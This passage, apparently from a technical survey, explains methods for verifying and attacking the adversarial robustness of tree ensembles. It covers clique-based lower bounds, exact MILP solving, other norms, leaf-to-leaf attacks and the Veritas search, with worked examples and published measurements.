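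This holds for every x′ in the ball, so v* ≤ b. If b is below zero, every allowed input gets a negative total and the original input is safe. The proof also covers the path calculation, because the nodes containing x′ overlap from one group to the next and so form one of the paths.

If b is zero or above, the result is inconclusive. A harmful change may exist, or the sum may include leaves that no input can reach together. Devos and colleagues point out that the method yields a full solution only when it has merged all the trees into one group. Until then, an unresolved result comes without an altered input to run through the model.

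Soundness requires only that the program keep every combination that an allowed input can reach, so this proof does not use the fact that boxes overlapping in pairs all share a point. That fact is needed to show that a full merge contains no impossible combinations and is therefore exact.

An error or shortcut in a program is safe if it can only raise b, because that only makes the verifier more conservative. Examples are keeping a leaf that the ball doesn't reach and drawing an edge between boxes that don't overlap. Dropping a reachable leaf can lower b and lead to a false proof, so the program should keep a leaf when rounding error makes it unclear whether its box touches the ball.

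### From a safe ε to a radius

Computing verified accuracy at a fixed ε requires only one test per input for a two-class model. Computing a lower bound on r* requires a binary search over ε, as with a complete verifier, except that an unresolved result counts as unsafe.

As ε grows, the ball reaches more leaves, so b never decreases. Every safe value of ε therefore lies below every unresolved one, and the search converges to the boundary between them. That boundary is at most r*, because every ε below it has a proof of safety.

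In the example, r* is 0.4. Trees 1 and 2 together contribute at most −0.5, so trees 3 and 4 have to contribute more than +0.5 for the total to be positive. They do so only when x₂ is above 0.9, where they contribute +1 − 0.3 = +0.7 and the total can reach +0.2. So x₂ has to change by slightly more than 0.4, while a change of about 0.1 is enough for x₁.

With trees 1 and 2 in one group and trees 3 and 4 in the other, the bound is −0.3 at ε = 0.4 and +0.2 when ε is just above 0.4. The boundary between safe and unresolved values of ε is therefore 0.4, which is exactly r*. A search that starts with the range from 0 to 1 finds 0.5 unresolved, 0.25 and 0.375 safe, and 0.4375 unresolved. After ten tests, the largest value found safe is about 0.3994 and the smallest found unresolved is about 0.4004.

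Only 0.3994 is a valid lower bound. A program that returned the upper end of the final range would report more than r*, and its verifier would appear unsound even though the only mistake was in the last line of the search. The final range also has to be narrow compared with r*. On one of Chen and colleagues' models, which detects web spam, the average r* is only 0.00076. Halving the range from 0 to 1 ten times leaves a width of about 0.001, so the search would return a lower bound of zero for many inputs.

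### The order of the trees matters

Reordering the trees of an ensemble doesn't change any prediction, since the total is the same in any order. But it can change the bound, because the clique method merges adjacent trees in the list. If the example's trees are listed in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, one round of merging in pairs combines tree 1 with tree 3 and tree 2 with tree 4. At ε = 0.2, the first pair can reach +1.5 and the second +1.9, so the bound is +3.4, the same as without merging.

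The reported radius falls to 0.1. Just above that value, the +1 leaf of tree 1 and the +1.5 leaf of tree 2 are both reachable, and the bound jumps from −1.3 to +1.7. The table compares the options. Its radii ignore the small error of the binary search.

| Groups | Final calculation | Bound at ε = 0.2 | Reported radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | simple sum | +3.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | simple sum | −0.3 | 0.4 |
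| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | simple sum | +3.4 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 together, 4 alone | simple sum | +0.4 | 0.15 |
| none, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | path | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| none, in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 | path | +3.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | path | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| all four together | not needed | −0.3 | 0.4 |

Two people could therefore run the same sound verifier on the same model and input, with the same T and L, and report 0.1 and 0.4. Both would be right, since the first result proves that no change of up to 0.1 is harmful and the second proves the same for changes up to 0.4. Because every row is a valid lower bound, one can also try several orders and keep the largest radius.

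Merging trees 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 makes the sum exact because one group uses only x₁ and the other only x₂, so the attacker can choose the worst node of each group independently. Deeper trees rarely allow this separation, because each tree tests several features and most groups share some of them.

The path calculation gives an exact bound despite the bad pairing for a different reason. When only two groups remain, each path is a pair of overlapping boxes, and every such pair corresponds to a real input. The calculation is therefore exact, though each group may be very large by then.

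Devos and colleagues object that the method has no guide to which merges will help, so most of its work leaves the bound unchanged. The second pairing is an example, and it also takes more work than the first, with four nodes in each group at ε = 0.2 instead of three. When two trees have no conflicts, merging them produces every possible combination and doesn't tighten the simple sum. They also object that the steps are coarse. With T = 2 there are at most ⌈log₂ K⌉ levels for K trees, or seven for a hundred trees, and each can take far more computation than the last, so in practice the program often stalls after a few. Their own program, Veritas, takes much finer steps because it adds one leaf at a time.

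### Boxes other than the ball

The proof still holds when the limit differs from feature to feature. Chen and colleagues note that the method works for any box of allowed inputs, so one can fix some features and let others vary freely. They use this to find features that can't change a given prediction on their own. For images of handwritten digits, they varied one pixel at a time and identified the pixels that could take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the predicted digit.

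Features that are individually unimportant cannot always be ignored as a group, as the four-tree example shows. If only x₂ varies, trees 1 and 2 stay at −3.5 and trees 3 and 4 together reach at most +0.7, so the total stays negative. If only x₁ varies, trees 3 and 4 stay at −0.8 and trees 1 and 2 together reach at most −0.5, so the total again stays negative. Changing both features, however, can flip the prediction.

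### Other norms

Unlike the ℓ∞ norm, most other norms make the features share one allowance, so changing one feature leaves less for the others. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all features, the ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ₀ norm counts the changed features. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended the clique method to these norms and worked out how hard exact verification becomes under them.

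The distance from an input to a box remains easy to compute. As before, one finds the gap between the input and the box on each feature. For ℓ₁ one adds up the gaps, for ℓ₂ one takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and for ℓ₀ one counts the gaps that aren't zero. A single tree is therefore easy to verify exactly under any of these norms, by checking the distance to each leaf with the wrong label. Ensembles are different:

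| Model | ℓ∞ | ℓ₀ | ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and other norms with 0 < p < ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| one tree | linear time | linear time | linear time |
| ensemble of stumps | polynomial time | little more than the time to sort the features | NP-complete |
| ensemble of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

For stumps under the ℓ₀ norm, the verifier calculates how far changing each feature can push the output toward the wrong class, then adds up the k largest effects, where k is the number of features the attacker may change. Under ℓ₁, features also differ in how much of the attacker's allowance they use, so the task becomes the knapsack problem. That problem is to decide whether some selection of items, each with a weight and a value, has a total weight of at most C and a total value of at least D.

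Wang and colleagues turn each item in a knapsack problem into a stump with its own feature. For the ℓ₁ norm, the distance from the input to the stump's threshold is the item's weight, and crossing the threshold lowers the ensemble's total by the item's value. The total starts at D, and the attacker can move the input by a distance of at most C. Setting aside how inputs exactly on a threshold are handled, the attacker can bring the total down to zero exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. For other values of p, the distances are the p-th roots of the weights.

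They also give a fast bound for stumps. It divides the attacker's allowance into small steps and goes through the features one at a time, calculating the worst total for each amount used. It always rounds in the attacker's favour, so the bound stays sound. On five datasets, the verified error under ℓ₁ was within 0.1 percentage points of the exact value from a MILP, and was calculated 40 to 120 times faster.

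### Why a ball that is not a box loosens the bound

In the clique method for ensembles of deeper trees, the proof about boxes that overlap in pairs no longer covers an ℓ₁ ball, because the ball's sides don't run along the feature axes. In two dimensions, the ball is a square standing on one corner.

The four-tree example shows what goes wrong. The ball and two leaf boxes can overlap in pairs even though no point belongs to all three. Under the ℓ₁ norm, the smallest harmful change has size 0.5, made up of 0.1 to bring x₁ down to 0.4 and slightly more than 0.4 to bring x₂ above 0.9. With ε = 0.45, the ball reaches the +1.5 leaf of tree 2, at a distance of 0.1, and the +1 leaf of tree 3, at a distance of 0.4. The boxes of these two leaves also overlap, but the nearest point of their common region is 0.5 away, outside the ball.

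Wang and colleagues therefore add a check. When the program finds a clique within a group, it computes the distance from the input to the clique's common box and discards the clique if that distance exceeds ε. The check takes time proportional to the number of features. Without it, the method would still be sound, since it would only keep too many combinations, but it would not be exact after a full merge. In the example, merging all four trees into one group gives the correct radius of 0.5 with the check, but only 0.4 without it.

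The pseudocode in the paper's appendix reverses this check, discarding the cliques within reach and keeping those outside. The main text states the check correctly. A program that followed the pseudocode literally could report a fragile input as robust, because the soundness proof depends on keeping every reachable combination.

Even with the correct check, the bound can be loose because the method lets each group use the full ε. Suppose the method merges tree 1 with tree 2 and tree 3 with tree 4, the pairing that was exact under ℓ∞. Just above ε = 0.4, the first group can reach −0.5 by changing x₁ by 0.1, and the second can reach +0.7 by changing x₂ by slightly more than 0.4. The method adds these values to get +0.2 and stops at a radius of 0.4, although the two changes total more than 0.5. Under ℓ∞, letting each group use the full ε does no harm when the groups share no features, because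 the attacker can change every feature by ε. Under ℓ₁, the changes to all features together must total at most ε, so the sum can be loose even when the groups' boxes don't conflict.

The ℓ∞ method can serve as a fallback for ℓ₁, because a change whose ℓ₁ size is at most ε can't alter any single feature by more than ε. A proof of safety under ℓ∞ therefore also holds under ℓ₁ for the same ε. With the same groups and final calculation, the extended method is never looser than this fallback, because it keeps only combinations that the ℓ∞ method also keeps. In the two-group example, both methods give 0.4.

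Wang and colleagues compared their ℓ₁ bound with a MILP on five ensembles of 20 trees each, using T = 3 and L = 2. The verified error matched the exact error on four datasets. On the fifth, where the task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, it was 8.8% instead of 8.6%. Computing the bound was about 2 to 8 times faster than solving the MILP. But these cases were easy, since the MILP took less than a tenth of a second per input and groups of up to nine trees left only three groups to add up. The close match is therefore weak evidence about ensembles with hundreds of trees.

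Which of two models is more robust can also depend on the norm, even when every figure is exact. On breast cancer data, Wang and colleagues compared two ensembles of stumps, one trained to resist ℓ∞ changes and the other to resist ℓ₁ changes. For ℓ∞ changes up to 0.3, the errors were 10.9% for the ℓ∞-trained model and 17.5% for the ℓ₁-trained one. For ℓ₁ changes up to 1.0, the errors were 99.3% for the ℓ∞-trained model and 35.8% for the ℓ₁-trained one.

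## Measurements of fast bounds and attacks against exact solutions

The soundness proof guarantees that the clique method never overstates r*, but it doesn't limit how far the bound can fall below r*. In the four-tree example, the reported radius ranged from a quarter of r* to r* itself, depending on how the trees were grouped. The gap can be measured only on trained models that an exact solver can handle.

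### The 2019 comparison

Chen and colleagues ran four methods on boosted trees for nine datasets. Breast-cancer and diabetes are small medical datasets, HIGGS comes from particle physics, and MNIST and Fashion-MNIST contain images of handwritten digits and clothing. The models range from 4 trees for breast-cancer to 1,000 for MNIST 2 vs. 6, which contains only the digits 2 and 6. Most trees have a depth of up to 8. Each dataset has one model with standard training and one trained to be robust.

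The MILP gives r*. The clique method, here with the simple sum, and a linear programming (LP) relaxation give lower bounds. An attack that uses only the predicted label gives an upper bound. The tables show the average radius, with average time per input in brackets. Averages are over 500 inputs, or 50 where marked with an asterisk.

Standard models:

| Dataset | LP relaxation | Clique method | r* (MILP) | Attack | Clique bound ÷ r* |
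|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.064 (0.009 s) | 0.208 (0.001 s) | 0.210 (0.012 s) | 0.221 (2.2 s) | 0.99 |
| covtype | 0.005* (154 s) | 0.022 (3.4 s) | 0.028* (355 s) | 0.058 (4.8 s) | 0.79 |
| diabetes | 0.015 (0.026 s) | 0.042 (0.018 s) | 0.049 (0.061 s) | 0.064 (1.7 s) | 0.86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.003* (15 min) | 0.012 (11.8 s) | 0.014* (19 min) | 0.048 (12.2 s) | 0.86 |
| HIGGS | 0.00035* (50 min) | 0.0022 (1.3 s) | 0.0028* (68 min) | 0.015 (3.8 s) | 0.79 |
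| ijcnn1 | 0.008 (2.7 s) | 0.026 (0.10 s) | 0.030 (4.6 s) | 0.047 (2.7 s) | 0.87 |
| MNIST | 0.003* (332 s) | 0.011 (5.1 s) | 0.011* (367 s) | 0.070 (11.1 s) | 1.00 |
| webspam | 0.0002 (40 s) | 0.0005 (0.40 s) | 0.00076 (47 s) | 0.027 (5.8 s) | 0.66 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.016 (11.6 s) | 0.046 (0.59 s) | 0.057 (23 s) | 0.152 (12.0 s) | 0.81 |

Robustly trained models:

| Dataset | LP relaxation | Clique method | r* (MILP) | Attack | Clique bound ÷ r* |
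|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.078 (0.008 s) | 0.399 (0.001 s) | 0.400 (0.009 s) | 0.404 (2.0 s) | 1.00 |
| covtype | 0.0053* (159 s) | 0.032 (4.8 s) | 0.046* (305 s) | 0.079 (0.48 s) | 0.70 |
| diabetes | 0.035 (0.013 s) | 0.109 (0.006 s) | 0.112 (0.034 s) | 0.137 (1.5 s) | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.009* (34 min) | 0.071 (18.0 s) | 0.091* (41 min) | 0.153 (13.9 s) | 0.78 |
| HIGGS | 0.00031* (54 min) | 0.0063 (1.4 s) | 0.0084* (59 min) | 0.023 (3.6 s) | 0.75 |
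| ijcnn1 | 0.009 (1.3 s) | 0.032 (0.58 s) | 0.036 (2.5 s) | 0.054 (2.6 s) | 0.89 |
| MNIST | 0.019* (515 s) | 0.253 (12.6 s) | 0.264* (615 s) | 0.367 (1.4 s) | 0.96 |
| webspam | 0.0024 (60 s) | 0.011 (0.35 s) | 0.015 (84 s) | 0.048 (5.0 s) | 0.73 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.039 (40 s) | 0.308 (3.7 s) | 0.313 (92 s) | 0.397 (17.2 s) | 0.98 |

The clique bound reaches between 66% and 100% of r* on the standard models and between 70% and 100% on the robust ones. The time it saves depends on how hard the model is. For breast-cancer the MILP needs about a hundredth of a second, so there is little reason to use a bound at all. For the standard HIGGS model, with 300 trees, the bound is over 3,000 times faster. At 68 minutes per input, 500 inputs would keep the solver busy for more than three weeks, while the clique method needs about 11 minutes. (For the standard ijcnn1 model the paper prints a speedup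 of 4.6, but its own times give 46.)

Exact solving is still slow. In 2025 experiments with the solver SCIP, Gerlach and colleagues found that solving time grew exponentially, or as a large polynomial, with both tree depth and the number of trees.

### Why the LP relaxation is so loose

The LP relaxation is the MILP with every yes/no variable allowed to take fractional values, and branch and bound starts by solving it. For the loan applicant, it gives 0.06 instead of 0.30. Its solution places the altered application 80% in the −1 leaf of tree A and 20% in the −3 leaf, and counts only a fifth of the 0.30 change in debt.

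On the trained models, the LP relaxation is about as loose, with bounds of 12% to 31% of r* on the standard models and 4% to 31% on the robust ones. It takes roughly 40% to 90% of the MILP's time, so it is hardly a fast bound. For HIGGS, it ranks the two models in the wrong order, giving the robust model a slightly lower bound although its r* is three times the standard model's.

The LP relaxation and the MILP have asterisks in the same rows, so these ratios, unlike the clique method's, compare samples of the same size, and probably the same inputs.

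### What the path calculation gains and costs

Chen and colleagues repeated the measurements using the path calculation instead of the simple sum. They merged less for some models to save time. The table shows some of the results, with the ratio to r* and the time per input.

| Model | Simple sum | Path calculation |
|---|---|---|
| covtype, standard | 0.79 (3.4 s) | 0.86 (5.7 s) |
| HIGGS, standard | 0.79 (1.3 s) | 0.82 (22.1 s) |
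| HIGGS, robust | 0.75 (1.4 s) | 0.82 (4.3 s) |
| ijcnn1, robust | 0.89 (0.58 s) | 0.97 (0.66 s) |
| MNIST, robust | 0.96 (12.6 s) | 1.00 (7.7 s) |
| webspam, standard | 0.66 (0.40 s) | 0.67 (3.3 s) |
| Fashion-MNIST, robust | 0.78 (18.0 s) | 0.78 (19.9 s) |

Compared with the simple sum, the path calculation lowered none of the ratios, and its largest gain was 8 percentage points. Its effect on computation varied widely. On the standard HIGGS model, a gain of 3 points took 17 times as much computation. On the robust MNIST model, the path calculation was both tighter and faster because it needed only one level of merging, while the simple sum had used two.

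On the robust Fashion-MNIST model, the better calculation did not improve the bound, which stayed at 78% of r*. This is one of the rows with an asterisk, and much of its apparent gap has a cause other than conflicts that neither calculation can find.

### Fifty inputs against five hundred

In the eight rows with asterisks, the ratio is the average bound over 500 inputs divided by the average r* over 50. The bound looks looser than it is if those 50 inputs are unusually robust, and tighter if they are unusually fragile. In the second case, the ratio could exceed 1 without any error in the verifier.

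Later measurements make it possible to check this. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked the same trained models and solved the MILP again, once with 50 inputs per large model and once with at least 500, for the robust models only. The last column is the 2019 bound divided by the average r* from the largest sample.

| Robust model | r*, 50 inputs (2019) | r*, 50 inputs (2020) | r*, 500 or more (2020) | Ratio in 2019 | Ratio with the largest sample |
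|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.091 | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| HIGGS | 0.0084 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| MNIST | 0.264 | 0.278 | 0.270 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

For Fashion-MNIST, the 50 inputs used in 2019 were probably more robust than most, and the bound is much better than it appears in the original table. For covtype, the sample made little difference, so the bound does seem loose. The new ratios still don't compare results on identical inputs, but an average over 500 inputs depends much less on a few unusual ones.

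The standard MNIST model shows an error in the other direction. Its perfect ratio of 1.00 came from an average bound of 0.011 and an average r* of 0.011. In 2020 the bound was also 0.011, but r* over 50 inputs was 0.014, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Rounding adds uncertainty, because even on identical inputs, two averages that both round to 0.011 could have a true ratio as low as 0.91.

The rows without asterisks are firmer evidence. Their ratios range from 0.66 to 0.99 on five standard models and from 0.73 to 1.00 on five robust ones. However, these rows exclude every model on which the MILP took minutes per input, where a fast bound would be most useful.

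### What an average radius hides

Even when both averages cover the same inputs, their ratio is not the typical ratio for an input. Suppose one input has r* = 0.40 and a bound of 0.40, and another has r* = 0.02 and a bound of 0.01. The ratio of the averages is 0.98, although the bound for the second input is half of r*. Inputs with a large radius dominate the averages, but fragile inputs matter most for judging whether a model is safe.

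An average radius also can't replace verified accuracy at a fixed ε. If every input has r* = 0.2, the average is 0.2 and robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 is 100%. If half the inputs have r* = 0.4 and the model misclassifies the rest, the average is the same but robust accuracy is 50%.

The robust MNIST model's average bound of 0.253 does not show how many inputs are verified at ε = 0.2. Chen and colleagues verified 78% of the test inputs at that size. Since the model's ordinary accuracy is 98%, about a fifth of the inputs are correctly classified but lack a proof.

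### An attack that moves from leaf to leaf

In the 2019 tables, the clique bound is usually much closer to r* than the attack is. On the standard webspam model, the attack's average distance is about 36 times r*, so the attack alone would make the model look far more robust than it is. Attacks of this kind follow the boundary between the two predictions in small steps, but in a tree ensemble that boundary runs along the edges of boxes and has many corners where the search gets stuck.

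The attack of Zhang and colleagues moves between combinations of leaves instead, changing the leaf in one tree at a time. At each step it looks at the combinations one change away that still give a wrong output and moves to the one nearest the original input. It stops when none of them is nearer than the current combination.

For the loan applicant, the search could start from income 0.60 and debt 0.85, at a distance of 0.35. This point falls in the −3 leaf of tree A and the −1 leaf of tree B, and the nearest point of that region is 0.30 from the applicant. Switching tree B to its +2 leaf gives a total of −1, which is still a rejection, at the same distance of 0.30. Switching tree A to its +2 leaf leads to an approval, so the attack can't use that neighbour. Because the attack breaks ties by straight-line distance, it prefers the change in debt alone, and the distance of 0.30 equals r*.

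To save time, the attack changes only trees whose boxes keep the current point from moving closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues prove that this never skips a closer neighbour. On the standard MNIST model, the attack examined about 368 combinations per step on average and took about 159 steps.

The search can still stop too early. Take a model with one feature x and three trees:

- Tree 1 gives +1 if x is below 0.5, and −1 otherwise.
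- Tree 2 gives 0 if x is below 0.2, and +2 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives 0 if x is below 0.1, and −2 otherwise.

The total is negative for x from 0.1 to below 0.2 and from 0.5 upwards, and positive elsewhere. For an input at x = 0 with a correct output above zero, r* is 0.1. A search that starts at x = 0.7 moves to 0.5 and stops, because the only neighbour it can reach has a positive total and getting to the negative region closer to the input takes a change in two trees at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from 20 random points, add random jumps and keep the best result.

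On the standard MNIST model, the new attack's average distance was 2.1 times the exact average. Three older attacks, which treat the model as a black box, averaged 4.0, 8.4 and 13.9 times the exact value. The exact average again covers only 50 inputs, but the attacks would rank the same whatever its value. The new attack's distance was between 1.00 and 2.15 times r* across all nine standard boosted models, and between 1.01 and 1.43 times r* on ten robust ones. On HIGGS, the new attack took 0.036 seconds per input, compared with 52 minutes for the MILP.

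The match was closer for random forests, between 1.00 and 1.17 times r* on nine datasets. Both methods covered 100 inputs here, so the sampling problem does not affect this comparison.

### Faster attacks on many inputs

Measuring a model's accuracy under attack means attacking thousands of inputs, usually from scratch each time. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* exploits the tendency of successful attacks to change the same small subset of features. In 10,000 successful attacks on a digit model and 10,000 on a web spam model, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the attacks.

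The method counts which features change most often in the first few hundred attacks. It then freezes the other features at their original values and removes every branch that becomes unreachable. An exact solver or a search program then attacks the smaller model. Any altered input that fools the smaller model also fools the full one, because it follows the same branches in both.

A failed search on the smaller model does not prove that no attack exists, because changing a frozen feature might still work. In the 2024 experiments, which covered ten datasets and three types of ensemble, the restricted search was 9 times faster on average, but it missed an existing attack for 7.5% of inputs on average and 17.1% at worst. A mixed mode repeats every failed or timed-out search on the full model, which reduces the average speedup to 4 times.

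The mixed mode finds an attack within a given ε whenever the full search would, so accuracy under attack stays the same, but the distances it reports can be larger. If the restricted search succeeds, the search ends there, even though a smaller change to a frozen feature might also have worked. For boosted trees on MNIST digits, the exact average distance was 0.006 and the mixed mode's was 0.020. For covtype, the figures were 0.018 and 0.038. Both sets of distances came from an exact solver, but in the mixed mode the solver was often minimising over fewer features.

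Some attacks also don't search for the smallest change. In these experiments, the search program Veritas searched for the change, within an allowance of 0.3, that made the model most confident in the wrong answer. Its average distance on the digit model was 0.289, almost 50 times the exact value. That is a valid upper bound on r* but a useless estimate of it. Veritas is more useful for measuring accuracy under attack at a fixed ε, where it had the same success rate as the leaf-to-leaf attack on four datasets and was 25 to 60 times faster.

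### Enclosing r* from both sides

Zhang and colleagues report a fast bound, an attack's distance and the exact values for the 2019 models. The table includes only the five datasets for which all three averages cover the same number of inputs.

| Dataset | Standard: bound | r* | Attack | Robust: bound | r* | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.220 | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.414 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
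| diabetes | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.119 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.311 | 0.317 | 0.331 |
| webspam | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.016 |

The interval between the bound and the attack is narrow for most of the robust models and wide for some of the standard ones. Its midpoint is a poor estimate of r*, because r* is much closer to the bound on the standard MNIST 2 vs. 6 model and closer to the attack on diabetes.

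When the MILP is too slow to run on a large sample, the interval may be the only result available. For the robust Fashion-MNIST model, the average r* over 500 inputs must lie between 0.075 and 0.098. The two fast methods together took about 14 seconds per input, while the MILP took 29 minutes per input and covered only 50 inputs.

At a fixed ε, lower bounds and attacks also leave fewer inputs for an exact solver. An input is robust if its lower bound is above ε, and it is not robust if the attack finds an adversarial example within distance ε. Only the remaining inputs need a MILP.

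### When a lower bound exceeds an attack's distance

A correct lower bound for an input can't exceed the distance of a working attack on it, because r* lies between the two. Suppose a verifier reports a lower bound of 0.33 for the loan applicant, and someone finds that raising debt from 0.50 to 0.81 leads to a rejection. That change is 0.31, so the verifier's bound is wrong.

Before concluding that the verifier is wrong, one should run the altered input through the real model and measure the change again, using the same feature scale and norm. Both programs must also use the same model, correct label and set of allowed inputs. If these checks pass and the excess is larger than rounding or the solver's tolerance can explain, the verifier has an error.

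Passing the check does not show that a verifier is sound. An error that inflated every exact radius by 20% could go unnoticed on the standard MNIST 2 vs. 6 model, where the attack's average distance is 49% above r*. The same error would probably show up on the robust model for the same data, where the average distance is only 4% above r*. It is therefore best to test a verifier on a model where the attack distance is close to r* or the exact answer is available.

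The check applies to each input separately. Comparing averages over different sets of inputs can wrongly suggest an error. For the robust ijcnn1 model, Zhang and colleagues report an average lower bound of 0.032 over 500 inputs in one table and an average attack distance of 0.025 over 5,000 inputs in another. On the 500 inputs, the attack's average is 0.038, which is above the lower bound, as it should be. The exact average is also higher on the 500 inputs (0.036) than on the 5,000 (0.022), so the larger sample probably contains a higher proportion of fragile inputs.

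Something similar seems to have happened in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*. For a robust random forest on road safety data, the average distance was 0.092 with all features free and 0.075 with most of them frozen. Freezing features cannot reduce the smallest distance for any single input. But the restricted search missed many of the attacks on this forest, and its average leaves out the inputs where it failed, which are probably the more robust ones.

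The MILP and attack results for Zaro's traffic detectors disagree, and the disagreement is unresolved. At ε = 0.2, the MILP certified that the XGBoost detector catches 100.0% of malicious flows under every allowed change, but an attack that tries values on both sides of the trees' split thresholds left only 99.7% detected. For the random forest, the MILP certified at least 99.8%, and the attack left 99.7% detected. The attack covered 1,032 flows in each of five runs, so the XGBoost difference is about 15 flows across all runs.

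The two methods may have used different flows. The attack also rounds whole-number features and reorders some values after each change, which might move a feature slightly outside its permitted range. Or the solver's constraints might exclude flows that should be allowed. Checking the flows that evaded detection against those constraints would settle the question. If one of them satisfied every constraint and came from a flow that the solver had certified, the certificate for that original flow would be wrong.

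## Experiments with limited search: why one verifier can give different answers

Two different lower bounds on r* can both be correct for the same input, because a fast bound depends on how far the verifier got before it stopped. A proof of safety and a working attack can't both be correct for the same input. Experiments with Veritas, a search program by Devos and colleagues, measure how much stopping early affects the bound.

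### How Veritas searches

Veritas looks for the highest total that any allowed input can get, and builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time. A state is a partial combination, with one leaf from each of the first few trees and boxes that all overlap. Each state s has a score,

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far and h(s) is an estimate of what the remaining trees can add. For each remaining tree, h(s) includes the largest leaf value that is still compatible with the state and the ball. Those leaves may conflict with each other, so the estimate can be too high but never too low.

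The search starts with no leaves chosen. At each step it expands the state with the highest score, which means replacing it with one new state for every compatible leaf of the next tree. In the four-tree example at ε = 0.2, the attacker tries to raise the total above zero. The starting score is +3.4, the same as the simple sum, and the search continues like this:

| Expansion | Leaves chosen so far | New states, with scores | Highest remaining score |
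|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | −2 (+0.4); +1 (+0.4) | +0.4 |
| 2 | −2 | −2, +1.5 (+0.4); −2, −1.5 (−2.6) | +0.4 |
| 3 | +1 | +1, −1.5 (+0.4) | +0.4 |
| 4 | −2, +1.5 | −2, +1.5, −0.5 (−0.6); −2, +1.5, +0.5 (−0.3) | +0.4 |
| 5 | +1, −1.5 | +1, −1.5, −0.5 (−0.6); +1, −1.5, +0.5 (−0.3) | −0.3 |

After five expansions, every remaining score is below zero, which proves that the input is safe. Veritas does not need to complete the combinations that start with −2 and −1.5, because their score is already too low.

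When the trees were in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, merging them in pairs left the clique method's simple sum at +3.4. Veritas needs only three expansions with the trees in that order. As soon as it picks a leaf of tree 1, its estimate leaves out the conflicting leaf of tree 2, wherever tree 2 is in the list. The order of the trees still affects how fast the bound tightens.

At any point in the search, the highest remaining score is an upper bound on the total. Every allowed input reaches one leaf per tree, so it belongs to exactly one of the remaining states, and its total can't exceed that state's score. If the state with the highest score has a leaf from every tree, its score contains no estimate and is the actual total for some allowed input. No other allowed input can have a higher total, so the answer is exact. In the worst case, reaching that point takes exponentially many expansions.

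### Finding real inputs along the way

The search described so far may run out of time before it completes a single combination. To get one sooner, Veritas can rank states by g(s) + w·h(s), with a weight w between 0 and 1. A low weight favours states with many leaves already chosen. Any complete combination corresponds to a real input, so its total is a lower bound on the highest possible total. If that total has the wrong sign, the input is a working attack. Veritas then raises w step by step, reusing the states it already has.

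Devos and colleagues also guarantee that the highest total is at most the total this weighted search finds, divided by w. This can't hold for negative totals. In the four-tree example, finding a combination worth −0.3 at w = 0.5 would imply that no input gets more than −0.6, which is less than the total already found. Proofs of safety don't depend on this guarantee, because the unweighted search gives a valid upper bound, which Devos and colleagues prefer in the conference version of their paper.

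*Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) describes a later version that avoids the division. It considers all states whose scores are within a fixed margin of the best and expands one of them, for example the one with the most leaves chosen. The first complete combination it finds is then at most that margin below the optimum. This version also skips any tree with only one reachable leaf left. In the example, tree 2 has only one reachable leaf once the +1 leaf of tree 1 is chosen, so the third expansion is unnecessary.

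### 1,260 binary searches on MNIST

In a 2020 preprint, Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the clique method on a boosted model for MNIST digits, with 50 trees of depth 5. For each of 1,260 binary searches, they picked a random image and a random wrong digit, and looked for the smallest change that would make the model score the wrong digit above the predicted one. Each search took ten steps, starting at ε = 20 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Each program had 10 seconds and 4 GB of memory per step. The clique method merged trees in pairs, level by level, until it finished or reached a limit.

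Veritas had the tighter bound on the total at every step, but this changed the binary search in only 15.5% of cases, or about 195 searches. The search uses only the sign of the bound, so −0.1 and −5 lead to the same next step. A looser bound affects the result only when it is zero or above and the tighter one is below zero. In the searches where this happened, Veritas reported a larger radius, and in the rest both programs reported the same radius.

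Veritas also proved its radius optimal in 99% of cases. Because pixel values are whole numbers, the smallest harmful change is also a whole number. If Veritas finds a working attack within 13.6 and proves that none exists within 12.3, the smallest harmful change must be 13. Together, the two percentages imply that the clique method also found the optimal radius in at least 83.5% of searches, although it couldn't prove that the radius was optimal.

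In 98% of the 12,600 steps, Veritas matched the clique method's best bound in less time, and in 59% it was more than 1,000 times faster. These results come from a single, fairly small model. The 2021 conference version omits the experiment, so the 15.5% and 99% figures appear only in the preprint.

### Stress tests on larger models

For a harder test, Devos and colleagues removed the ball and looked for the highest total that a model can give to any input. They tested models with 50 to 400 trees and several depths on four datasets, with a limit of 120 seconds. Veritas found tighter bounds than the clique method throughout, though on two models for insurance claims (the Allstate dataset) it didn't complete a single combination in time.

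They then generated 2,160 problems per dataset by restricting random features to random intervals. The easiest problems left 10% of the leaves reachable, and the hardest left nearly all of them reachable. The models had 25 to 200 trees of depth 3 to 8, and each program had 30 seconds. The table shows the share of problems each program solved exactly, averaged over the model sizes.

| Dataset | Veritas | Clique method |
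|---|---|---|
| California housing | 96% | 35% |
| Covertype | 80% | 17% |
| Higgs | 35% | 9% |
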